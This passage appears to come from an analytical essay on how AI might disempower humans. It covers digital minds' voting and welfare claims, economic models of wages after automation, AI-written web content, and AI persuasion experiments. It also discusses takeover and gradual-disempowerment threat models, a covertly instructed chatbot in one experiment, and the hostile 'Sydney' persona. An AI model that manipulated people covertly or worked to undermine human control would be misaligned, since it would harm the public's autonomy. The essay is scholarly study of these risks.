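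Many people propose a universal basic income to support those who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose governments share out 82 trillion dollars a year equally, which comes to $10,000 for each human. If the digital minds in the worked example also qualify, the payment falls to about $5,000 in year 13 and about $78 in year 20. If a digital mind were 120 times cheaper to keep, $78 would go as far for it as about $9,300 does for a person, so it could live on a payment on which a human would starve. These figures assume that the fund stays the same size. Digital workers would also enlarge the economy, and the payment would not fall if the fund grew as fast as the population. Shulman and Bostrom worry that digital minds would multiply faster than any budget could grow.

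*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This answers the charge of discrimination, but the higher payments would be hard to afford in some years, though they would eventually become cheap as digital minds multiplied. If each human received 120 times as much as each digital mind, humans would take nearly half of the budget in year 20 but less than a thousandth by year 30, because the number of digital minds would grow while the human population stayed at 8.2 billion.

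Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise, in which humans keep 0.01% of a vastly larger economy, is based on that arithmetic. But equal payments are only one way to share, and if the aim were to do the most good with each dollar, the money would go to the minds that are cheapest to keep. Those might be digital minds, since a day of human life might cost as much as a year of digital life.

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being out of resources than any human can. They say that a simple utilitarian, who wants only to maximise total well-being, would have to give all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful to them.

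The same forum post points out that this depends little on how many digital minds there are. If a trillion minds each needed as much as a person to live equally well, they would have most of the world's well-being, but none of them would have a better claim to the next loaf of bread than a human, whereas a single mind that could turn a loaf into a lifetime of joy would have a much better one. The number of minds matters here mostly because more claimants make resources scarcer.

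Shulman and Bostrom observe that if small minds produce more welfare than big ones from the same resources, insects may already have far more total capacity for welfare than humans do. So far, almost nobody has concluded that we should give insects our farmland, perhaps because people doubt that insects feel much or don't accept every implication of adding up welfare. Digital minds might have more influence because, unlike insects, they could argue their own case.

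### Repairs and their costs

The bluntest way to keep digital minds from outvoting humans is to deny them the vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. Emma has to live under society's rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and her makers keep her from developing political views in case these annoy users. If Emma has the same interest as a human in shaping the rules she lives under, denying her the vote wrongs her.

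*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a middle course. It makes a case for giving digital people protective rights, such as the right to hold property or make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people legitimate power. Emma would be better off under this arrangement but would still have no say.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Then nobody could gain votes by multiplying, and a mind that never copied itself would keep a full vote. But after twenty years, two copies of Emma might have different friends and opposite politics, and each would still have half a vote because of copying that happened before either had formed those views. The rule also needs a test for what counts as a copy, because a manufacturer that wanted more voters could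 change each copy slightly and call them all originals.

Arbel and colleagues propose a way around a similar problem, in which the law creates its own units. These would be companies that AIs run and humans own, and each could act only by using a unique digital certificate. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so over time each company should come to behave like a single agent. This might work for lawsuits, but it would be a poor basis for votes, because anyone who could register one company could register a thousand, and humans would own them all.

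Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, societies would surely restrict its use. Parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. Similar rules for digital minds would limit both the number of voters and the cost of welfare.

Limits on copying digital minds would also be intrusive. Anyone with enough hardware could break them in private, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to monitor and govern what happens on any computer capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned ones. They also suggest that the law might restrict the political power of illegal copies to discourage people from making them. But a copy doesn't choose how it comes into existence, so this would penalize the copy instead of the person who made it.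 The limits on copying would have to be enforced before a copy starts running, because deleting it afterwards might amount to killing someone.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar instead raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutions and deal with each other somewhat as nations do. Digital minds could then outnumber humans by any margin without outvoting them. But the two populations would probably share power grids, land and an economy, and would need some joint way to settle disputes over these. Any joint body would have to decide how many votes each side had.

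### Whether this is like counting a race

People who worry that another group is multiplying too fast, and want rules to stop it from outvoting their own, have usually been worried about other humans, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. The "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory uses the same word. The French writer Renaud Camus popularised the phrase, and the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 used it as the title of his manifesto.

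Shulman and Bostrom write that before anyone defends special privileges for humans, we would need to ask whether that position is akin to "some doctrine of racial supremacy". They don't answer directly. They allow that our duties to a mind very unlike ours might differ from our duties to people, because it might need different things. But they point out that this can't justify treating a close digital copy of a human brain worse than a human, or neglecting a mind whose needs are greater than ours.

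They also consider the idea that we may favour those closer to us, as states favour their own citizens. This doesn't single out humans either, since a person may have closer ties to a digital colleague than to a stranger on another continent. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people have long excluded others on the grounds that they only seem to reason, and that demanding proof of inner feeling would set a test that humans can't pass either.

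One reply is that copying differs from human reproduction in its speed and in who controls it. Even a human population with very large families takes around twenty years to double, and its children grow up and make their own decisions. A single company could double a digital population in an afternoon. The worry is then about the company, which supports limits on whoever does the copying but not treating Emma as a threat if nobody has ever copied her.

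Another reply is that makers could engineer a digital mind's loyalties. Bostrom and Shulman think that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate their creation. This argument needs care, because bigots have often accused minorities of voting as a bloc on outside orders, as American anti-Catholics accused Catholics of obeying the Pope. But a developer can train a system to favour a party, and an inspector might be able to detect it. So the argument seems good against particular minds whose training is known, and weak as a presumption against digital minds in general.

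It also creates a difficulty for people who want to protect humans. One of Shulman and Bostrom's ideas is to create a supermajority of digital minds who want to uphold human rights and privileges. But it is hard to rely on engineered loyalty in these minds while saying that it disqualifies other people's digital voters. Shulman and Bostrom defend the idea partly by arguing that a digital mind has no natural default, so its makers have to give it some preferences. They suggest adding respect for humans in a light way that causes the mind no inner conflict, but any other maker could defend its own choice of preferences on the same grounds.

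The most useful reply is to ask whether we would accept the same limits on ourselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could produce exact adult duplicates, we would change the rules so that nobody could win an election by making the most clones. A rule limiting the votes of copies would then apply to anyone who copies themselves, whether biological or digital, including people who had uploaded their own minds. Shared votes and limits on mass copying seem to pass this test, but denying the vote to every digital mind doesn't, because we wouldn't disenfranchise a human merely for being able to make duplicates.

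The test gives a less comfortable answer when a population grows more slowly. Most of us wouldn't accept a birth limit on a human group whose population doubled every twenty years, and China's one-child policy, which led officials to force abortions and sterilisations on women, shows what enforcing one can involve. A limit becomes reasonable at some doubling time between twenty years and an afternoon, but the argument gives no way to tell where. A limit on starting new copies of digital minds would do less harm to those already alive than a limit on pregnancy, unless digital minds cared about having copies as much as people care about having children.

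Protecting a minority is also different from keeping a group dominant, which is what believers in the Great Replacement want for their own group. Shulman and Bostrom compare protections for humans with the support societies already give to minorities that are expensive to look after, such as the elderly, the disabled and, in their example, the British Royal Family. None of these groups needs to be a majority to receive it. Humans could likewise ask for enough to live on and control of their own affairs, and could offer the same to digital minds. A law requiring humans to remain a fixed fraction of all minds would be much harder to defend, because the government could comply just by preventing other minds from existing, and the law would not keep humans fed or self-governing.

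## Humans whose work the economy no longer needs

Most people get food and housing by doing paid work. If machines did all that work better and more cheaply, humans would lose their role as workers. But humans have other roles in the economy, and could lose some of these while keeping others.

People take part in an economy as workers, as consumers whose purchases influence what producers make, and as owners and managers who decide what to build next. A retired teacher no longer works, but she still buys things, and her pension fund owns shares in companies. An heir whose trustees control his fortune may spend lavishly without ever having worked or chosen an investment. Humans as a whole could likewise stop working and remain the economy's customers, even if they no longer decided what to build next.

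### What people gain when others need them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose all three roles without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. People take part in large systems, such as economies, states and cultures, that give them a good deal of what they want. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because a great many strangers, mostly looking after their own interests, grow, ship and brew it.
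2. People keep these systems working for them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without them. A government that lives on taxes has reason to keep its taxpayers productive, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. If AI takes over human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can run the factory without the strikers.
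4. Some systems already reward things that harm people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that profits from addictive entertainment could learn faster what keeps people hooked.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking, and companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same.
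6. Eventually humans can't command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps can't even feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this hard to stop. A firm that requires human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but face few equivalent costs for AI. Students may avoid professions they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer skilled workers and giving firms more reason to automate. Competing governments face similar pressure to automate their armies and civil services.

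In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a related argument by comparing AI to oil. Some resource-rich states neglect their citizens because they get their money from resources rather than from taxing people's work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their wealth from AI to have just as little reason to invest in ordinary people.

Oil states are a useful but inconclusive comparison. Norway has produced oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that institutions already in place can survive when a state depends less on its citizens. But oil states still need people to staff their ministries and police forces, and a state that ran these with AI would need its citizens even less.

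Being needed doesn't always protect workers. Plantation owners in the American South held enslaved workers by force because they needed them. The ability to withhold something that others need seems to protect people, but it isn't the only protection. Pensioners in rich democracies mostly do little paid work, but politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers and everyone else expects to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that votes matter only while officials, judges and soldiers are willing to act on them, and that AI could take over those jobs too.

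### Losing importance and losing income

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of economic disempowerment. In the mild version, which they call relative disempowerment, humans remain wealthy, perhaps because they own shares or receive a universal income, but they matter less and less to the economy. Output grows quickly, but a growing share of it serves AI operations, as data centres do, and AI systems make more and more of the spending decisions.

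In the severe version, called absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might stop making some goods that only humans need once humans are a small part of the market. Other goods would be cheap, so people might have plenty of entertainment but not enough of some necessities.

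If a field earns $1,000 a year growing wheat and a data centre offers $20,000 a year for the site, the owner will probably take the offer. If enough owners do the same, bread becomes more expensive everywhere. Landowners can pay the higher price out of their rents, but people who have only their labour to sell can't unless their wages rise too. The mild version could therefore become the severe one for some people while others grow rich.

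The usual remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Giving people shares instead of payments might help, since seizing property is usually harder than cutting a benefit. But property rights also depend on courts and police.

### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work. He assumes that any task needs only a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

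He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't grow forever unless the economy does more and more bottleneck work, or that work becomes infinitely valuable. Growing food and producing energy are likely examples of bottleneck work. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and judging court cases, which people value but which don't have to expand for the economy to keep growing.

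In this model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If they did everything except build houses, and the number of builders stayed the same, other goods would become abundant. Houses would become so expensive by comparison that it would be worth using compute to build them. Humans might keep building houses alongside the machines or move into supplementary work.

Wages would then depend on what it costs a computer to do the same job. If the compute that could replace an accountant rented for $40,000 a year, nobody would pay her more than that, but employers would pay her about that much because hiring her would free the compute for other work. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated would earn less than it would cost to automate it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

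If all work is bottleneck work, long-run output is *Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is total compute, *H* is the compute needed to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output per unit of compute. Workers together earn *AH*, so labour's share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows and *H* stays fixed, that share falls towards zero, but wages do not fall towards zero.

Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain performs, the 8.2 billion people alive today would match roughly 80,000 to 8 million times the world's current computing capacity. If compute doubled every year, machines would catch up in 16 to 23 years. Labour's share of income would then be a half, and ten years later it would be about 0.1%. The estimates for the brain are very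 rough, and machines might need far more or far less compute than a brain to do the same work.

The model's outlook for total wages is better, and Restrepo expects them to be at least as high as they were before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most to output, so these workers must have added, and earned, at least that much outside the zone.

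This argument is about workers as a group, and some of them could still lose a lot. If compute is plentiful and firms automate each job as soon as the software is good enough, Restrepo finds that workers' wages drop suddenly when machines take over the last task that only those workers could do. The argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Farmers in the AI-free zone would need land and would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents taken together would still be higher than before. But a worker who rents her home could still be worse off, because she pays land rent rather than receiving it.

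In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo shows workers gaining from a move from no automation to complete automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. They also note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. Finally, they worry that the owners of AI would turn their wealth into political power, and that workers might then no longer receive what their work adds to output. This last objection seems the most serious, because the model depends on the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to decay.

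### A machine economy beside a human one

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed these questions with two economists, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of the research organisation Epoch. Patel described an economy with two parts, one in which machines build factories and do research, mostly for each other, and one in which humans serve humans in jobs such as barista or dancer. People would spend some of their money on machine-made goods, but machines would have no use for a coffee made by a human, so little money would flow back to the human part. Patel suggested that the human part would then keep shrinking as a share of the economy.

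To see how quickly this could happen, suppose that everything produced for people, including by machines, makes up 99% of an economy and grows 3% a year. Production that serves only the machine economy makes up the other 1% and grows 30% a year. If the whole economy starts at 100, it develops like this:

| Years | Human-serving part | Machine part | Human-serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
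| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 0.9% |

The two parts are equal after about 20 years. After 40, the human-serving part is under 1% of the economy, although it has grown every year and is more than three times its original size. Growth in the whole economy rises from about 3% a year to almost 30%, so anyone watching only that number would think things were going extremely well. The timing depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. If the machine part grew 10% a year instead, the two would be equal after about 70 years.

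The table leaves out competition between the two parts. By year 40 the machine part is more than a hundred times larger and could outbid people for land or electricity. The human-serving part might then not keep growing at 3%.

A share of the economy measures what things are worth, not how many of them there are. Patel noted that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because each transistor became worth much less. Robots could multiply in the same way without taking over the economy, if people stopped caring much about having more of what robots make.

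### Work that people want humans to do

People who had all the machine-made goods they wanted might spend the rest of their money on things only humans can provide. Imas told Patel that there may be a large "relational sector", meaning goods and services that buyers value partly because a human was involved. For example, a doctor might leave paperwork to AI but still deliver the diagnosis in person because patients will pay more for that.

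In an experiment that Imas described, people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it much more highly if they thought a person had made it than if they thought AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the value of the AI-made one did not change. Imas thinks that buyers of the single print felt a connection with the artist. This is some evidence that people want more than the object, but the preference for human work is probably stronger in art than in most other goods, and the results suggest that the extra value people place on it shrinks as more copies are made.

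Trammell doubts that the relational sector will be large. He asked Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongolian economist long ago who expects automation. This economist might reason that people will soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell's best guess is that this will continue, though he thinks it could go either way. Imas declined to predict because nobody has good data on how much extra people will pay for a human.

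Demand for human work depends largely on who is buying. Humans may tire of machine-made goods, but a company can keep reinvesting everything it earns in more machines. Its owners might be people who enjoy being rich, or it might have no human owners.

Even if Trammell is right, everyone could still have a job. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators pay to see. In year 40, the human-serving part of the economy could be mostly coaches, cooks and carers who earn three times what they do now. But the machine part would grow just as fast without them, so humans could be economically marginalized even with full employment.

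People could also live on their assets, as retirees do. Someone who invested $10,000 in the machine economy and reinvested a 30% return every year would have about $1.9 million after 20 years. Ownership can last much longer than wages. Suppose humans own 99% of all capital and AI-run firms with no human owners own the other 1%. Both earn 30% a year, but humans spend a fifth of their return while the firms reinvest everything. After 40 years, humans still own about 94% of the total.

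However, many people own no assets that would grow like this, and even a house might not. The comparison with retirement is also imperfect, because workers support pensioners partly in the hope of drawing a pension themselves. If all of humanity retired, the machines doing the work would not have that reason to keep paying.

### How far the present is from the models

Nothing like this has happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. The official measure of labour's share in American businesses outside farming was around 54% in late 2025, its lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the fall came before generative AI, so it is poor evidence that AI is already taking workers' income. Economists also disagree about whether labour's share has fallen at all. Imas told Patel that some of the apparent decline may come from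 changes in accounting methods.

Highly automated industries still depend on people. Trammell pointed out that only about half the value of American computers and electronics goes to capital when economists count the whole supply chain, including the work that went into the machines that make them. He expects that some goods will eventually need no human labour at any stage, which would be new.

Imas also pointed out that employment among people of prime working age was higher in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. He saw little sign of mass automation in the data, apart from perhaps slower hiring of junior software developers. That would fit what Drago and Laine call "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring at the entry level and then automate upwards. But slower hiring of junior developers could have many causes, and the same figures could appear even if AI never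 got much further.

Forecasts don't help much. Imas described a review which found that economists disagree widely in their predictions about AI and jobs. Thompson and colleagues cite research on computer vision which estimated that, for many tasks machines could already do, hiring humans would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. That suggests the transition could be slow, but other kinds of AI may become cheaper faster, and work that doesn't need cameras or other equipment may be easier to automate.

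A slow transition can still be hard on people. Imas gave the example of American telephone operators, whom machines gradually replaced between 1920 and 1940. Most found other jobs, but at lower pay and often with less work than they wanted.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse and ignore feedback that would slow it down. People who believe a technology threatens them tend to organise against it, whether or not they are right. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising, since many are highly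 skilled professionals.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies and public debate more tightly. In some places, people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might form a political bloc to defend those companies, and people who lost work to AI might form another to oppose them. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once.

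This seems a good criticism of any claim that gradual disempowerment is the likeliest future. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop it. They answer partly that economic power would buy political and cultural influence, and partly that a state with AI-run surveillance and police could prevent unrest before it spread. But the second answer assumes that the state has already automated its police. Until then, it needs human officers, who may have brothers and sisters among the protesters.

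Resistance also has the best chance while the economy still needs human work, which may be before most people feel threatened. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts, and a strike by people whose work machines already do would achieve much less. Mass layoffs might provoke resistance early enough, but a slow loss of jobs like that of the telephone operators might not. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

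### Replacement or lost bargaining power

Machines that take over people's jobs replace those people as workers, as tractors replaced horses. But it is strange to mourn this on behalf of the species, since many people would happily give up their jobs if their income were secure.

Bargaining power is different, because it doesn't pass from workers to machines. When a factory automates, its former workers lose the power to strike, and its owners, who are usually human, become stronger. If a thousand people owned all the world's machines, most of humanity could be as powerless as the ten billion in the opening case. But this would be a human oligarchy, because those thousand people would still decide what the economy did.

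Digital minds would replace humans as decision-makers only if owners also stopped making decisions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee closely. If dismissing an AI manager would bankrupt the firm, and every possible successor is another AI whose decisions no human can follow, the owner may still hold the shares but is no longer the decision-maker.

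Humans whose work had no economic value could still hold power, at least for a while. European landowners did little productive work for centuries and still ran their countries, because they owned the land and controlled the courts and armies. Many lost that control after governments began to depend more on factory workers and conscripts, who could ask for the vote in return.

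## Humans who no longer shape culture

People can have little economic power and still change what others sing and believe. Black Americans in the early twentieth century had little wealth and, in most of the South, no effective vote, yet the blues and jazz they created changed what people listened to all over the world. Humans who no longer mattered to production might also keep shaping the songs, stories and moral ideas of everyone else, including digital minds.

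### Makers, selectors and audiences

Cultural influence has three roles: making works and ideas, selecting which of them spread, and being the audience they have to reach. For a song, these roles belong to whoever writes it, whoever picks it out from other songs, and whoever listens.

Machines can take over any one of these roles while humans keep the other two. If a hotel owner asks an AI to describe a room, then approves the text and posts it for guests, the machine is only the maker. If a video platform's software decides which home-made videos each viewer sees next, the machine is a selector. If a shopkeeper writes product descriptions mainly so that AI shopping assistants will pick them up, the machine is the audience, or at least the first one.

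Most people never publish anything, but they influence culture by repeating some things and ignoring others, as villagers did when they retold some folk tales and forgot the rest. Recommendation software learns from what viewers click, so viewers still have some say in what it shows them. This influence is weaker than that of an editor or a parent, because a click shows what caught someone's attention, which may not be what they would have chosen if asked.

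### What ties culture to human interests

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, practices, values and works of art as things that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes helps the community that adopts it, and neighbouring communities copy it. A practice that badly damages its community tends to disappear with it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. People also steer culture on purpose, for example through schools and criticism.

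These ties are loose. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and the communities that did so survived. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection is imperfect. They claim only that a culture's need for living people to carry it has limited how harmful it could become.

AI could weaken human influence on culture in several ways. AI producers can compete with the best human artists without surpassing them, because they are cheap and can tailor a story or song to one person. Software that selects what people see can test far more variations of addictive content than any publisher can. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam, and they might have much less time to get used to convincing fake videos or skilful propaganda bots. AI companions can offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from anyone else, and may also become their source of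 news and advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that once enough of cultural life runs through such systems, opting out would be as hard as going to court without a lawyer.

Culture made by AI still depends on people. An AI-written song has to get people to listen, and it would disappear if its listeners died out. That dependence ends only when machines themselves become an audience that can keep an idea going. An ideology ruinous to humans could then outlast its human followers, since a sect of AI systems would not need children or converts. The shift to machine audiences seems the most important step in the argument, and also the most speculative.

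Kulveit and colleagues' nearest example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it easily, but its spread also depended on people who found it fascinating.

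### How much of the web AI writes

Researchers have measured the maker's role by running AI detectors over large samples of web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, covers English-language pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published websites, and *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles.

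| Count | Pages examined | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | 35% |
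| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The two estimates for English pages, 10% and 33%, differ threefold even though both teams used the same public archive and the same detector. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for both detectors' mistakes. They measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, which contain almost no AI text, and missed detections on texts of known origin. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted the pages that the detector flagged. They were also looking for pages that AI had written or substantially edited, which may be a stricter standard. The size of the gap is a good reason to treat any single figure as rough.

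Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages is now rising by about 8 percentage points a year, faster than before. Both could be true. If half of new articles are AI-written, the share among all pages will keep rising as new pages are added, though this wouldn't explain why the rise has sped up. Visokay and colleagues also count the pages of shops, hairdressers and local clubs, which may have started using AI later than publishers did.

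Graphite reports error rates below 2% for its three detectors. However, it tested how often they miss AI writing only on articles written entirely by AI, and many people now edit AI drafts or have AI edit their own. Detectors are even less useful for judging a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

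AI may also write a smaller share of what people read than of what is online. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6% of pages from the most heavily linked websites and 27.5% from the least linked. Graphite says AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, and suspects they get less traffic, though it didn't measure this. If so, human writers depend on software for some of their remaining audience, because it selects what those services show.

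### Whether people talk and write like chatbots

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; since extended to April 2026) examines speech, where people cannot paste in a chatbot's words. The researchers transcribed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts and compared the use of words that ChatGPT favours with a forecast based on other words that had followed similar trends before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than forecast between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was clear for only 13.

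Then "delve" fell to 15% below the forecast. Journalists and social media users had begun to mock it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also stopped favouring it. The change in the models alone would probably have returned the word to its old level, so the further drop suggests people were avoiding it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common.

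People may usually not notice when a chatbot influences how they speak. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from each other to a similar degree, but a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people, so one system's habits can spread much further than one person's. The experiment covered only a few minutes, though, and a change in word choice is much smaller than a change in values.

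There is better evidence that AI narrows the range of what people write. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) presents as typical, raters found stories more creative when the writers had AI help, but the stories were also more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, puts the average loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect based on only six measurements. AI can also narrow people's choices outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who improved by using AI analysis but converged on similar openings.

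AI's influence on culture sometimes looks like one human culture displacing another. In an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers, AI suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western ways of writing (*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 2024).

The effect of AI on people's writing seems to depend heavily on how they use it. A randomized trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that heavy users' essays clustered together and felt less like their own voice. People who only asked the AI for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays much closer to those of people without it. The effect may also be temporary. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students' essays contained a lot of AI text while they had access to AI, but no traces of it a week later when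 they wrote without it, which is reassuring only if people often write without AI.

On the web as a whole, Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were about a third more similar in meaning to one another than other sites were. They found no significant trend towards a uniform style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed believed there was one. But they had only 33 months of data, so they could easily have missed a modest trend.

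### Machines that persuade

Whoever persuades best has an advantage in deciding which ideas spread. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them.

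The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they did slightly better but still lost. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

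The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied with almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

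Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Participants were paid to spend about 14 minutes talking with a stranger, which few people would do with a campaign's chatbot. So the result is strong evidence about text conversations but weaker evidence about who would win a real political argument.

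It also doesn't show humans losing influence to machines, because humans chose the positions that the AI defended. Hackenburg and colleagues worry mainly that power would go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide what they argue for. They also think cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. Humanity as a whole would lose influence only if machines also chose which causes to argue for.

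### A film, a norm and a literature

If a studio asks an AI for a romantic comedy and millions of people love it, screenwriters have lost work. But human influence over culture has shrunk only a little, because humans commissioned the film, chose to see it and told their friends about it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) proposes studying where a person steps in during a mostly automated process. That question is useful here because a producer can shape a script by rejecting drafts.

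The case changes if nobody commissions anything. Software could make a new film for each viewer every night and adjust it to whatever keeps that person watching. Viewers' reactions would then determine everything about the films, but only in much the way that cats influence cat food by eating it or leaving it. Because no two people would see the same film, viewers couldn't recommend one to anyone or argue about whether it deserved its success.

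Suppose that AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf come to treat any offer as expired after ten seconds without an answer. Machines started the custom, and it spreads because other machines follow it. If it governs only dealings between agents, humans have lost nothing they used to have. But if people sell in the same market, anyone who answers by hand loses the sale. They then have to live by a custom that nobody persuaded them to accept. This seems a clearer loss of human influence than the romantic comedy, although fewer people would think of it as culture. It would no longer be a loss if a legislature could make the agents wait a day.

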